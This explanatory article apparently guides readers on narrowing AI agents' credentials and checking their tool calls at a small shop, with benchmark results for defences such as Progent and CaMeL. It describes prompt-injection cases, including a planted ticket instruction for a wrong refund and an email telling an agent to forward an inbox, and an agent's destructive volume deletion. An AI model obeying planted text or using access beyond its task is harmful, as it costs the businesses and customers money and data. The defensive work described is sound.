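GitHub, which hosts software projects, gives an example of a short policy. It runs automated workflows, such as a script that builds a program whenever someone changes the code, and gives each one a temporary token. The workflow's author can set that token's access to code, issues and other resources separately, as read, write or none. For a workflow that only copies the code and builds it, GitHub (2021) describes this setting as sufficient:

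```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
```

Here "contents" means the project's code. The token gets no access to anything the policy leaves out, apart from basic metadata, so the workflow can't change the code or close an issue.

A company can also base a credential's permissions on the ones a task actually uses. GitHub released a tool that monitors workflows and recommends the minimum permissions they need. This suits a script, which makes much the same calls every time. An agent may do the same task differently later and need a permission it never used during monitoring. The service will then refuse the request, and a person can decide whether to widen the credential.

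### Hidden tools and working keys

Many agent frameworks let a company choose which tools to show the model. Showing fewer tools prevents some mistakes, but the key those tools use keeps all its permissions, because the service that checks the key never receives the list of tools.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause to happen, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. Its example is a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a classic personal access token, an older and broader type. With the "repo" scope, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository (a project's store of code) that its user can open. But summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools.

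If the company hides the other 38 tools, the two visible ones still work on the user's private repositories, because hiding some tools doesn't restrict the arguments the others accept. If the assistant can run commands and read the file containing the token, it can also send GitHub the same request a hidden tool would have sent. Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's volume in much the same way.

GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which an owner can restrict to reading one repository. Parkinson and colleagues point out that such a token would have prevented a reported attack in which text in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private repositories. But the same token would be too narrow if the user next asked the agent to fix a failing build, so some permissions have to change during the work.

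An engineer can test the limits on an agent's credential without running the agent. The engineer uses the credential from a command line to try something forbidden in a test account, such as deleting a spare server or reading the settings table. If the request succeeds, the agent has that permission, even if its tool list doesn't include the action.

### Pellworth before and after

The table applies the method to Pellworth, which now has a support agent and an operations agent. The last column lists what the new credential still can't control.

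| Access | Before | After | Still uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Administrator password | Support agent's role can read two views, for orders and stock | Which customer's order the agent looks up |
| Cloud account | Token for the whole account | Operations agent's role can restart two web servers and enlarge their disks; it can't delete anything, copy disks or read secrets | Needless restarts |
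| Payment processor | Full secret key | Support agent's restricted key can read payments and create refunds | Refund amounts, and whether the camera came back |
| Blockchain node | Key that can query the chain and submit transactions | Operations agent's key allows three methods that read data | Whether the node's answers are true |
| Wallet | Private key | No key; a signing service applies the wallet's rules | Whether an approved supplier's invoice is genuine |
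| Identity | Five credentials that one engineer set up for one agent | A separate identity, owner and set of credentials for each agent | One agent's influence on the other |

A view is a saved query that works like a table. Pellworth's order view could include the items, delivery status and payment reference but leave out the customer's address and phone number. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can let a role read a view without giving it access to the tables underneath. But the view normally reads those tables with its owner's permissions, so row-level security may not restrict the agent as intended. The engineer should also check the database's stored functions, because any role can run a new function by default, and some functions run with their owner's permissions.

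The cloud role needs a list of permitted actions. A list of forbidden actions would be easy to get wrong, because an agent that can't delete a server may still be able to edit the script the server runs at start-up. The server would run the edited script at its next restart, and the script could print the server's other credentials. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder likewise recommended that systems refuse access unless a rule permits it.

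The new role can't open the server or copy its disks, so the loss it could cause falls from the earlier $75,000 to the cost of unwanted restarts and extra storage.

For the node, `eth_getBalance`, `eth_call` and `eth_getTransactionReceipt` are enough to check whether a customer has paid. The agent no longer needs to broadcast transactions, since the signing service can submit supplier payments with its own node key.

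### When the provider has no suitable scope

Like Railway and Chainstack, other providers may not offer the limits a company wants, and limits on amounts and recipients are often missing. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues observe in *PAuth* that OAuth grants permission for an operation such as "transfer", even though the user's task implies something much more specific, such as transferring $100 to Bob. Pellworth has the same problem if its processor can restrict a key to refunds but can't cap the size of each refund.

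One solution is to put a small program between the agent and the processor. This refund service would hold the restricted key and accept only an order number. It would check the payment and the return, as the Varda attack suggests, apply the $2,000 and $5,000 limits, and then send the refund. The agent would have a credential for the refund service but not for the processor.

The daily limit works like the total budget in the x402 example and would stop a run of $1,900 refunds after the second. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and identified limits on combined actions as one of the two main gaps in existing designs.

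The refund service removes the risk only if it runs where the operations agent cannot edit its code or read its memory. Pellworth also has to maintain the service, which may be too much work for a task that comes up twice a month. In that case, the company can withhold the broad key from the agent and have a person use it to do the task.

### A separate identity for each agent

If an agent works through an engineer's own account, its deletions appear in the logs under the engineer's name, and cancelling the agent's access also locks the engineer out. Microsoft (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and an explicit purpose. It also advises companies to assign roles by task, control which tools an agent can use and keep records of what it does.

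Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, a service for building agents, creates these identities automatically. An administrator assigns roles to the identity, and when the agent calls a tool, Foundry issues an access token with a limited scope. Microsoft says one benefit is that developers don't have to put secrets in prompts or code. This would also keep those secrets away from routers and model providers.

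In Entra, Microsoft's identity system, agents with separate identities can still share login credentials. Each agent's identity holds its permissions, but a "blueprint" holds the credentials, and several agents can share one blueprint. Compass Security (2026) warns that someone who steals a blueprint's credentials may be able to affect every agent identity attached to it. On the graph of Pellworth's credentials, a shared blueprint would add an arrow from the blueprint to each agent. Pellworth could avoid this shared risk by giving each of its two agents its own blueprint.

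Microsoft cautions that Entra allows every token request from an agent unless the company has set a Conditional Access policy, which is a rule for when Entra may issue a token. Without a policy, the agent's roles still limit what it can do with the token, but no rule blocks agents the company hasn't approved. A policy for agent identities doesn't cover the separate user accounts that some agents have, so a company that uses both needs two policies.

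An agent's identity shows which agent acted, but not who requested the action. Surapani and colleagues argue that a company should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and let people contest it afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably do all three. Pellworth could start by recording the employee's name and request with each refund the agent issues.

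### How much permission goes unused

Two large measurements suggest that tight scoping is rare. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows. They quote both figures accurately, but each needs some context, and neither study covered AI agents.

The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's (2023) summary of its own report on cloud permissions, which covered identities belonging to both people and programs. More than half of these identities had every permission on every resource, and an account like that will use only a tiny share of its permissions however busy it is. In the full report, these "super admins" used under 2% of their permissions on average, and more than 40% of them were workload identities, meaning programs, which are the category closest to agents.

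Some unused permissions are necessary. A company may go years without restoring a backup and still need somebody who can. Microsoft also sells tools for managing permissions, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) gives a later figure of 2% and classes half of the granted permissions as high-risk. The 2% is a share of 51,000 permissions granted to 209 million identities, so it must refer to kinds of permission. Because the earlier figure is the share of its own permissions that an identity uses, the two figures don't show that use doubled.

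The GitHub figure comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, in which Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories. They counted a workflow as over-privileged if it could write to the repository, on the principle that software for building and testing code shouldn't be able to change it. The count therefore includes a few workflows that needed write access, for example to publish a new version.

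The 99.8% figure mostly reflects people accepting defaults. GitHub gave every workflow write access unless its author changed the setting, and almost nobody did. GitLab, a rival service, didn't give workflows write access to code by default.

GitHub has since made tokens read-only by default for new organisations and for new repositories outside organisations, but it did not change existing ones (GitHub, 2023). When it released its monitoring tool, GitHub reported that a significant number of workflows still had full write access they didn't need. The 99.8% figure is therefore out of date for new projects, though old ones may still have the original setting. Ma and colleagues' survey of database connectors is more direct evidence for agents, and it also found excess permissions in the setup instructions.

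### When two scopes are both the smallest

Least privilege assumes that a task has one smallest sufficient set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) tested this assumption using the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. The Microsoft table covers Graph, the interface through which programs reach a company's Microsoft accounts, devices and data. The Google tables cover 517 services.

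Xu counts one set of permissions as smaller than another only if the larger set allows everything the smaller one does, and more. For 29.8% to 33.3% of the Graph tasks, depending on the type of access, at least two different sets were each sufficient, and neither could be made smaller and still work. The same was true of 3.2% of the Google tasks based on a single resource.

In BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, a program that needs to read a project's metadata can use a scope called `bigquery`, which covers 286 methods in 10 services and lets it change data. Or it can use `cloud-platform.read-only`, which doesn't let it change anything but covers 565 methods in 27 services. Pellworth would choose the read-only scope if it mainly feared another deletion like the one at PocketOS, and `bigquery` if it mainly feared a leak.

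A provider's risk rating may not be enough to choose between permissions. Microsoft rates most Graph permissions from 1 to 4. One Graph task, which involves granting permissions to other applications, has two minimal permission options. Microsoft rates both 4, although one gives access to 355 endpoints and the other to 11.

Xu generated the tasks from how the tables group their operations, so the percentages don't show how often a working agent faces this choice. They do show a limit of the benchmarks, because Yang and colleagues had reviewers discard scenarios in which it was unclear which tool had more privilege.

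Xu also had six frontier models choose from lists that mixed minimal and larger sets of permissions. They picked a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures: the number of operations, write operations and services reached, and the extent of administrative power. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions.

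### Asking a model to write the permissions

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models write a list of permissions, which is harder than choosing from one. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic tasks for an agent working at a computer's command line. Before the agent starts, a model reads the task, inspects the environment and writes a policy that sets which files the agent may read, change or run.

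People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. The benchmark also runs each policy to test whether the agent can still finish the task and whether an attack succeeds.

In the same test, frontier models often left out permissions the task required and granted others that were unused or sensitive. A company can't correct both errors by telling the model to be stricter or more generous. At Pellworth, a stricter policy might remove access to the settings table but still omit the order view, so the agent would fail.

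Giving the models more time to reason didn't help either. Each failed more consistently in its own way. Some wrote broad policies that exposed sensitive files, and others wrote tight policies that broke the task.

Yan and colleagues got better results with two separate steps. The model first reasons through the task and lists everything it might need. It then checks whether each entry has a basis in the task and whether it is sensitive. For models that tended to be too strict, this raised the success rate on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8%. It also reduced successful attacks on every model tested.

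The study dates from May and covers files, so it is uncertain how well current models would write a policy for a payment key or a cloud role. Pellworth could still use the two-step method for a first draft, run the agent under that draft on a copy of its systems, and have the engineer approve the result. Tasks will fail in the trial if permissions are too strict but not if they are too generous, so the engineer should spend most of the review looking for permissions that are too generous.

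A different benchmark, in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), is also called AuthBench. It has 100 user tasks and 634 harmful calls, and it tests whether an authorisation system called PAuth stops an agent from departing from the task. It does not measure how well models write policies.

### Stripe Projects

An agent can also acquire new credentials by itself. The payments company Stripe offers Stripe Projects, a command-line tool that lets developers and their agents sign up for outside services. Stripe's documentation lists more than 60 providers, including Supabase, Railway, Vercel and OpenRouter. A single command can open an account, create a database and fetch its password. Stripe handles the billing, and the provider gets a payment token instead of the customer's card details.

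The tool stores an encrypted copy of each credential in the project's folder and another copy in Stripe's Secret Store. It also writes a plain-text copy to a file, normally named `.env`, for the developer's programs to use. It makes this file readable only by the user's account on that computer and excludes it from version control, which prevents a common kind of leak. But a coding agent usually runs under the same account, so it can read the file too. Stripe tells agents never to display the values, but this instruction doesn't stop them from opening the file.

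Developers using Stripe Projects can keep separate credentials for development and production, and agents start in development. Banna, who leads the product, writes in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that an agent going "off-script" therefore "won't access or impact your production environment".

The documentation supports the weaker claim that starting an agent in development should prevent some accidents, because an agent that makes a careless change without switching environments will damage only test systems. Commands apply to whichever environment is active, and one short command switches to another. Stripe states that agents use the same commands as people, and describes no login that works only for development. Two environments can also share a resource, so if someone adds the live database to the development environment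 for convenience, the tool writes that database's password to the development file.

The "global" spending limit is also easy to misread because it applies to each provider separately. A $100 limit allows $300 of spending across three providers and $6,000 across 60. To cap total spending, the developer has to set a limit for each provider so that together they add up to the budget. The command that changes a limit accepts the new amount directly and can skip its prompts, and the documentation mentions no separate approval for an increase. Circle's emailed code for its agent wallets has weaknesses, but it does put the decision to raise a limit outside the agent's normal commands.

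Stripe Projects does make some good habits easier. It can replace a service's credential with one command, which would have saved time for companies that had to replace keys after the Drift theft. Developers no longer need to paste keys from one website into another. Stripe also sets up the services in accounts the customer owns, so the customer can still manage them directly.

The drawback is that anyone with access to a company's Stripe Projects account can list its projects, choose one and download its credentials into an empty folder on another computer. The tool also stores keys that developers add themselves. If Pellworth put its original five credentials there, the Stripe login would have a reachable loss of at least $305,000, the same as the original cloud token. The documentation for adding a service also doesn't describe a way to narrow the credential, so its scope depends on what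 the provider issues.

For a new app with no customers, the convenience is probably worth it, since a thief would find little to steal and the spending limits cap the bill. Pellworth has a live shop, so it should keep its production database, payment key and wallet out of Stripe Projects. The engineer can still use Stripe Projects to create test services, then give the agent a computer that has only the development file and no Stripe login.

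## Narrowing permissions while the agent works

Pellworth's support agent can now create refunds of up to $2,000, but its limits don't change between tasks. When an employee asks for a refund on one order, the agent's credential also permits refunds on every other order.

Software between the model and its tools can apply tighter limits for each task by checking each call before the runtime sends it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that they control which tools an agent has but don't authorise individual calls by default. Pellworth would have to add that check itself.

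### What the check needs to know

According to Surapani and colleagues, the decision depends on who made the request and through which agents, the operation, its target and arguments, the permission delegated for the task, the time and session, and where the information behind the call came from. Unlike the payment processor, a check in the runtime can use the employee's message and the records the agent has read.

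The check then allows the call, refuses it or refers it to a person. Even if its code works as designed, it can fail because the policy is too loose or too strict, or because the facts behind the call are out of date. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) raises the problem of outdated facts for checks that evaluate one call at a time. For example, if the agent confirms at 9:00 that nobody has refunded an order, and an employee refunds it by hand at 9:20, the agent's own refund at 9:30 still matches the policy.

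A rule can also crash. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a checker that lets its operator choose whether a rule that fails to run allows the call or counts against it. For refunds, Pellworth should count the failure against the call.

### A refund request with three outcomes

Suppose Pellworth extends its refund service to handle partial refunds, so the agent now supplies an order number, a payment reference and an amount. An employee writes, "Order 4471 arrived with a cracked lens. Refund the lens." Before the agent reads any records, the policy has two rules:

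```
allow look_up_order when order == 4471
allow create_refund when order == 4471 and amount <= 2000
```

The database shows a camera body for $480 and a lens for $160, both paid for in one card payment. The policy can now replace the second rule with a tighter one:

```
allow create_refund when order == 4471
                     and payment == "pay_88"
                     and amount <= 160
```

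The agent requests a $160 refund on that payment, and the check allows it.

The customer's ticket also contains a planted instruction to refund $480 on order 4502. That order is real, and its camera is back in the warehouse for a repair, so the payment key and the refund service would both allow the refund. The task's policy covers only order 4471, so the check blocks the call.

Suppose the employee had written only, "Order 4471 arrived with a cracked lens and needs a refund." That could mean $160 for the lens or $640 for the whole order. A $640 limit allows either amount, and a $160 limit blocks a full refund that the employee may have promised. The software has to ask the employee which amount they meant, because even a Pellworth rule to refund only damaged items wouldn't show that.

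*MasDrift* (2026) includes a scope check in which a separate model compares the call's arguments with one rule and returns "match", "mismatch" or "uncertain". If that model fails, the system treats the result as uncertain, not as permission.

These rules apply to each call separately, so the agent could send the $160 refund twice. To prevent this, either the policy must drop the rule after the first refund, or the refund service must count the refunds it sends.

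### Rules that tighten as the agent reads

The policy in the refund example follows a design that Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built and tested in *Progent*. Each Progent rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when their arguments meet certain conditions. Forbidding rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. By default it returns an error explaining the refusal, so the agent can carry on with the rest of the task.

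A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. After each tool call, the model decides, without seeing the result, whether the policy might need to change. If so, it reads the result and drafts a new policy.

Planted text in the result could influence that draft. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to compare the new policy with the old one. The change takes effect automatically if the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. Otherwise, it counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions.

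Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy has to expand so the agent can read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow posts to that name only. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Following it would require another expansion of the policy.

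Both expansions come from text in an email. The solver can identify them as expansions but can't determine which one the user wants, so whoever approves them has to decide.

AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. With GPT-4o running the agent and writing the policies, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On ASB, a benchmark with ten other agent scenarios, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

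In these tests the researchers automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user, so the solver blocked nothing. The 1.0% reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies and how strictly Progent enforced them. Attack success on AgentDojo was 2.5% when the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task. It was 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but the researchers assumed the reviewer would never approve a malicious recipient. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few expansions to check.

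*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, and that planted text may loosen those policies during an update. The solver prevents them from being loosened silently, but this doesn't help a user who approves everything. Shi and colleagues also tested attacks on the policy updates themselves, with automatic approval still on, and found only marginally higher success rates.

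### Choosing permissions for a plan and tools for a step

Progent depends on a model to write good rules. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, instead calculate permissions from the OAuth scopes that services already publish. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope looks up which scopes permit each call in it. It then chooses a set of scopes that covers every planned call at the lowest total cost:

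total cost = sum of the number of methods that each chosen scope permits

The calculation matters because scopes overlap, so choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the best overall set. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 methods (single operations, such as reading a calendar entry) work under more than one branch of the permission hierarchy.

Xu points out that the paper doesn't discuss whether the lowest-scoring set of permissions is the only minimal one. The result also depends on how sets are scored. The `bigquery` scope in Xu's example permits fewer methods across all of Google's services than the read-only alternative, so it would score lower by that count, even though it lets a program change data.

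If the plan needs a scope the agent doesn't have, MiniScope prompts the user to refuse it or allow it once, for the session or always. It keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks each call before forwarding it. If the agent follows an instruction in an email to delete a message, but the user has granted only read access, the attempted deletion triggers a new request that the user can refuse.

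MiniScope wouldn't stop the refund on order 4502, because that refund needs the same scope as the legitimate one. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that only change a call's arguments or use another tool within the same scope.

The MiniScope tests measured permissions, delay and confirmation prompts, but not whether attacks succeeded or tasks were completed. They used made-up requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. When proprietary language models from 2025 chose the permissions instead, they matched MiniScope's minimal set for 70% to 83% of requests, while open models matched it for 20% to 34%. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

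The solver also found excess permissions in real products. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods, but its actions needed scopes covering only 32. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete email, although it was presented as read-only.

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) limits which tools an agent has at each step. Before deployment, AgenTRIM examines the agent's code and test runs to find its tools, then labels each one low or high risk. By default, tools that only read are low risk and tools that change something are high risk.

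At each step, the agent proposes one or more calls. If all of them are low risk, AgenTRIM lets the agent keep access to every low-risk tool. If all are high risk, the agent gets only the tools it proposed. If the calls are mixed, AgenTRIM permits the low-risk tools and postpones the high-risk ones to a later step. A language model acting as a judge must approve each high-risk call.

The judge receives a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning. For the refund on order 4502, the judge should detect that the task concerns order 4471. But AgenTRIM writes the summary partly from tool results, so planted text could still reach the judge through the summary.

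On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgenTRIM reduced the attack success rate from 24.3% to 2.3%. The share of tasks the agent completed rose from 71.1% to 77.1% without attacks and from 60.4% to 69.2% during attacks. AgenTRIM's extra steps nearly doubled running time and cost.

Attacks still succeeded in 12.7% of the Slack cases. Most of these came from a single planted instruction, which told the agent to visit a website and worked about half the time. Visiting a website counts as reading, so the judge never reviewed the call. A web request can also send data out, so a company could label that tool high risk. But if every tool is labelled high risk, the agent completes far fewer tasks.

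### Tracing where a value came from

In the refund example, the employee supplied the order number, but the $160 came from the database. A policy written before the agent reads anything can specify the order number but not the amount.

*Least-Privilege Auditing* accepts that limitation. The model that writes its rules gets the user's objective and the full list of tools, but nothing from the session. It restricts only the values that the objective determines and leaves values the agent must look up unrestricted. Text planted in the session therefore can't influence the rules, but the agent could refund any amount on order 4471 that the refund service accepts.

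*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) uses the same timing for coding agents, setting a limit on permissions for the whole task before any code or tool output is available. When the agent delegates work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's permissions must stay within that limit.

PAuth, from Sharma and colleagues, also covers values that have to be looked up. Submitting a task authorises only the operations needed to carry it out faithfully. PAuth derives a "slice" for each service from the request, which specifies the calls that service should expect. In the refund example, the slice might permit one refund of the lens's price against the payment recorded for order 4471, whatever that price and payment turn out to be.

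PAuth then attaches an "envelope" to each value, recording where the value came from. The payment processor could verify that the $160 was the lens price from the order lookup, and reject a $480 figure copied from the ticket. This check is stronger than a spending limit, but Pellworth's processor would have to support it. An envelope also can't show that the price in the database is correct, and an ambiguous request can produce an ambiguous slice.

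CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted data from determining which actions the agent takes. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. For the refund, the program would look up order 4471, find the lens price and refund it. A second model can read the ticket and extract facts from it but can't call tools. The planted instruction about order 4502 can't add a step to the program, because the first model never reads it.

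If the program uses the second model to identify which item broke, text planted in the ticket could still make it return "camera body", which would turn a $160 refund into a $480 one. CaMeL therefore tracks where each value came from and applies rules before a tool uses it. It can't easily handle a request like the one about Alice's email, because the user wants the agent to take its tasks from text that CaMeL treats as untrusted.

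*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) groups CaMeL with several related designs, including FIDES, ACE and DRIFT. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and as confidential or public, then carries those labels through the agent's work, but someone has to label the data sources first. ACE plans with generic apps before choosing real ones, so a malicious app's description can't influence the plan. DRIFT has a model write rules for the task, but Shi and colleagues note that it lacks a solver to verify changes to those rules.

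These designs can make an agent less useful. Fixed rules based on data labels have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, partly because they block actions the user would have wanted. Betser and colleagues report that attacks on CaMeL rarely succeeded, but that it completed very few tasks. This is weak evidence about CaMeL because they took the results from another paper and the models differed.

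### Giving permissions a running cost

The designs above restrict an agent's calls but don't give it a reason to prefer a less powerful plan. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which shows the agent what each permission would cost while it is still planning. The agent starts with a small set of free permissions. It can borrow others for a limited time, within bounds its owner has set, and pays for them from a budget that gradually refills. The cost per minute is

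cost rate = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each borrowed permission has a weight w, which might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. It also has a multiplier h, which starts at 1 and is higher for permissions the agent requests soon after others, so requests made in a burst count for more.

The multiplier s rises as the agent acquires more of a forbidden combination of three things: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to communicate outside or change something. It equals 1 ÷ (1 − the fraction of the three already present), so it is 1.5 when one is present and 3 when two are. The system refuses the third regardless of the remaining budget.

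In the paper's example, a coding agent has to fix a public project that won't build. Read access uses 1.5 units a minute, and read and write access together use 12. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, adds write access for another six and then gives up both permissions. Including a small addition for the second request, it uses 93 units. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

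In a second example, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The system refuses the request to publish because that would complete the forbidden combination. But by the time the budget runs out, the agent has had read access to eight private projects for 11 to 18 minutes each, which is plenty of time to copy them. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a budget limits exposure but does not limit harm.

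These figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the model. They don't measure attack success, completed tasks or false refusals. The October experiment that labelled tools with privilege costs suggests that agents respond to these labels, but it had no budget to enforce.

The forbidden combination would also be a problem at Pellworth, where the support agent reads a ticket from a stranger, looks up the customer's order and issues a refund. If Pellworth classes order records as sensitive, the system would refuse every refund once the agent had read a ticket and looked up an order in the same session. The restriction lasts for the whole session, so giving up access to the records wouldn't lift it.

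Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the owner approve an exception each time or pass cleaned-up input to a separate session. Pellworth could do the latter with a form that accepts only an order number and an item code, so that a second agent could issue the refund without reading the ticket. Text planted in the ticket could still cause the wrong order number to be entered, so the number would have to come from the employee's request.

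### What the tests leave out

This table gives the measured results for attacks and completed tasks, as percentages without and then with each defence.

| Design | Test, with GPT-4o | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9, then 1.0 | Little change | Little change |
| Progent | ASB | 70.3, then 3.9 | Little change | Not reported |
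| AgenTRIM | AgentDojo | 24.3, then 2.3 | 71.1, then 77.1 | 60.4, then 69.2 |

The two AgentDojo results don't show which design is better, because attack success rates differed by 15.6 percentage points before either defence was added, and the Progent tests left out two of the benchmark's attack tasks. GPT-4o is also several generations old. In the Progent tests, attacks on the newer Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only 6.8% of the time with no added defence, and 0.5% with Progent.

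Neither paper reports how often its checks refused a legitimate call. The task completion rate measures this only indirectly, because an agent can recover from a wrong refusal or fail for another reason. AgenTRIM's progress summaries also help agents that get stuck repeating the same call, so its higher completion rate could hide some wrong refusals. During attacks on the banking tasks, completion fell from 76.5% to 72.4%.

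Attack success also covers only the attacks that researchers try. A defence could block all of them and still leave the agent able to delete a database, if none of them involved deleting one. Zhu and colleagues measure unneeded permission more directly, by dividing the number of methods that a model's chosen scopes permit by the number that MiniScope's scopes permit. For tasks involving several apps, the ratio was 1.12 for GPT-5 and 2.19 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

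Agents can also retain permissions after using them. *CreepScope* (2026), which concerns this retained access, distinguishes authorising each call correctly from maintaining least privilege throughout a permission's life. At Pellworth, the rule for order 4471 is correct when the agent refunds the lens. If the rule is still in the policy an hour later, a planted message in the same session could cause the agent to request another $160 under it.

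## Approvals, delayed deletion and recovery

A refund can satisfy every rule in Pellworth's policy and still be wrong, for example because an employee typed the wrong order number. The damage then depends on how soon somebody notices the mistake and whether the refund can be undone.

### What Pellworth can undo

| Action | Can Pellworth undo it? | Most useful protection |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong change to database records | Yes, if it has a copy from before the change | Backup |
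| Deletion of a storage volume | Yes, until the provider destroys the data, or later from a separate copy | Delay and backup |
| Leak of customer records | No | Beforehand, a cap on how many records the agent can read; afterwards, nothing |
| Card payment or refund | Sometimes, with help from the recipient or a bank | Cap, with approval for large amounts |
| Blockchain transfer | Rarely | Cap, delay or approval before signing |

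If the agent set the price of every camera to $19 at 14:05 and nobody noticed until 16:00, Pellworth would lose about two hours of genuine orders by restoring the whole database to 14:04. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes a better method, point-in-time recovery, which keeps a continuous log of changes and can rebuild the database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks. The rebuilt copy runs beside the live database, so Pellworth could copy the old prices across and keep the new orders. It would still have to deal with customers who had bought cameras for $19. Pellworth has to turn the feature on in advance, because the log can't cover changes made before it started.

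Restoring a backup doesn't undo a leak. Pellworth can replace a stolen password, but not a customer's address or purchase history. A daily cap on how many records an agent can read limits the size of a leak, and it can be low, because a support agent needs far fewer records in a day than the Drift thieves could export with one query.

### Railway's 48-hour delay

Until August 2025, deleting a volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, was final. Railway's *Changelog #0252* (2025) announced a 48-hour grace period during which a customer could restore a deleted volume with one click.

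The delay was one of several checks on deletions through the web dashboard. Abdelwahab explains in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* that the server first confirms that the user is an administrator and asks for a second login factor if the user has set one up. It then emails the administrators, waits 48 hours and destroys the data if nobody has cancelled. But the code he published deletes the volume immediately if the request doesn't ask for a delay or doesn't identify a user.

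Deletions through the API had no delay, and another customer had lost a volume that way before PocketOS did. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), posted on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, describes how the user deleted the wrong volume while using the API to fix a conflict between two volumes. A Railway employee replied that the API deletes immediately and permanently, as its documentation warned, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The employee didn't mention the off-site disaster copies from which Railway later restored PocketOS's data, so customers can't count on those copies.

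Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) on 1 May that API deletions now have the same 48-hour delay. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups. If both delays had existed in April, Crane could have restored his database within minutes of discovering the deletion.

The delay covers deleting a volume but apparently not wiping one, which empties the volume but leaves it in place. Railway's *Backups* still warned in December 2026 that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help after replacing a production volume. The person who replied offered the grace period only if the customer had deleted the old volume, not wiped it.

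An agent can also destroy data without deleting the volume. In the forum thread *Volume data loss*, a customer found empty tables on a volume that Railway's support bot described as healthy. Nobody had deleted the volume, so there was no deletion to cancel, and the customer had never set up backups. Pellworth's original database password would allow an agent to cause this kind of loss.

Forty-eight hours is also short for a small company. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 pm on Friday, the data disappears at 6 pm on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. Some providers let the customer choose a longer period. AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) describes such a feature for deleted volumes.

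A delay can confuse whoever requested the deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes deleting an unwanted volume, getting a success message and then finding the volume still listed. The customer tried several other methods before learning that the first deletion had worked and the volume was in its 48-hour window. An agent might react the same way and look for a more drastic method. meirelon suggested that the message say the volume is "queued for deletion".

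Railway emails administrators a restoration link, which is harmless in the hands of Pellworth's agent because it can only cancel a deletion. But if the agent has access to that mailbox, a planted instruction could make it delete the email before anyone reads it, so the alert should also go somewhere the agent can't access.

### Backups the agent cannot delete

A thief with Pellworth's original cloud token can delete every backup in the same cloud account, so ten backups there protect against that thief no better than one. The NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* recommends that backup services refuse destructive requests from every customer account, including those of administrators and backup programs. A customer who needs to delete a backup early would authorise the deletion through a separate channel agreed in advance.

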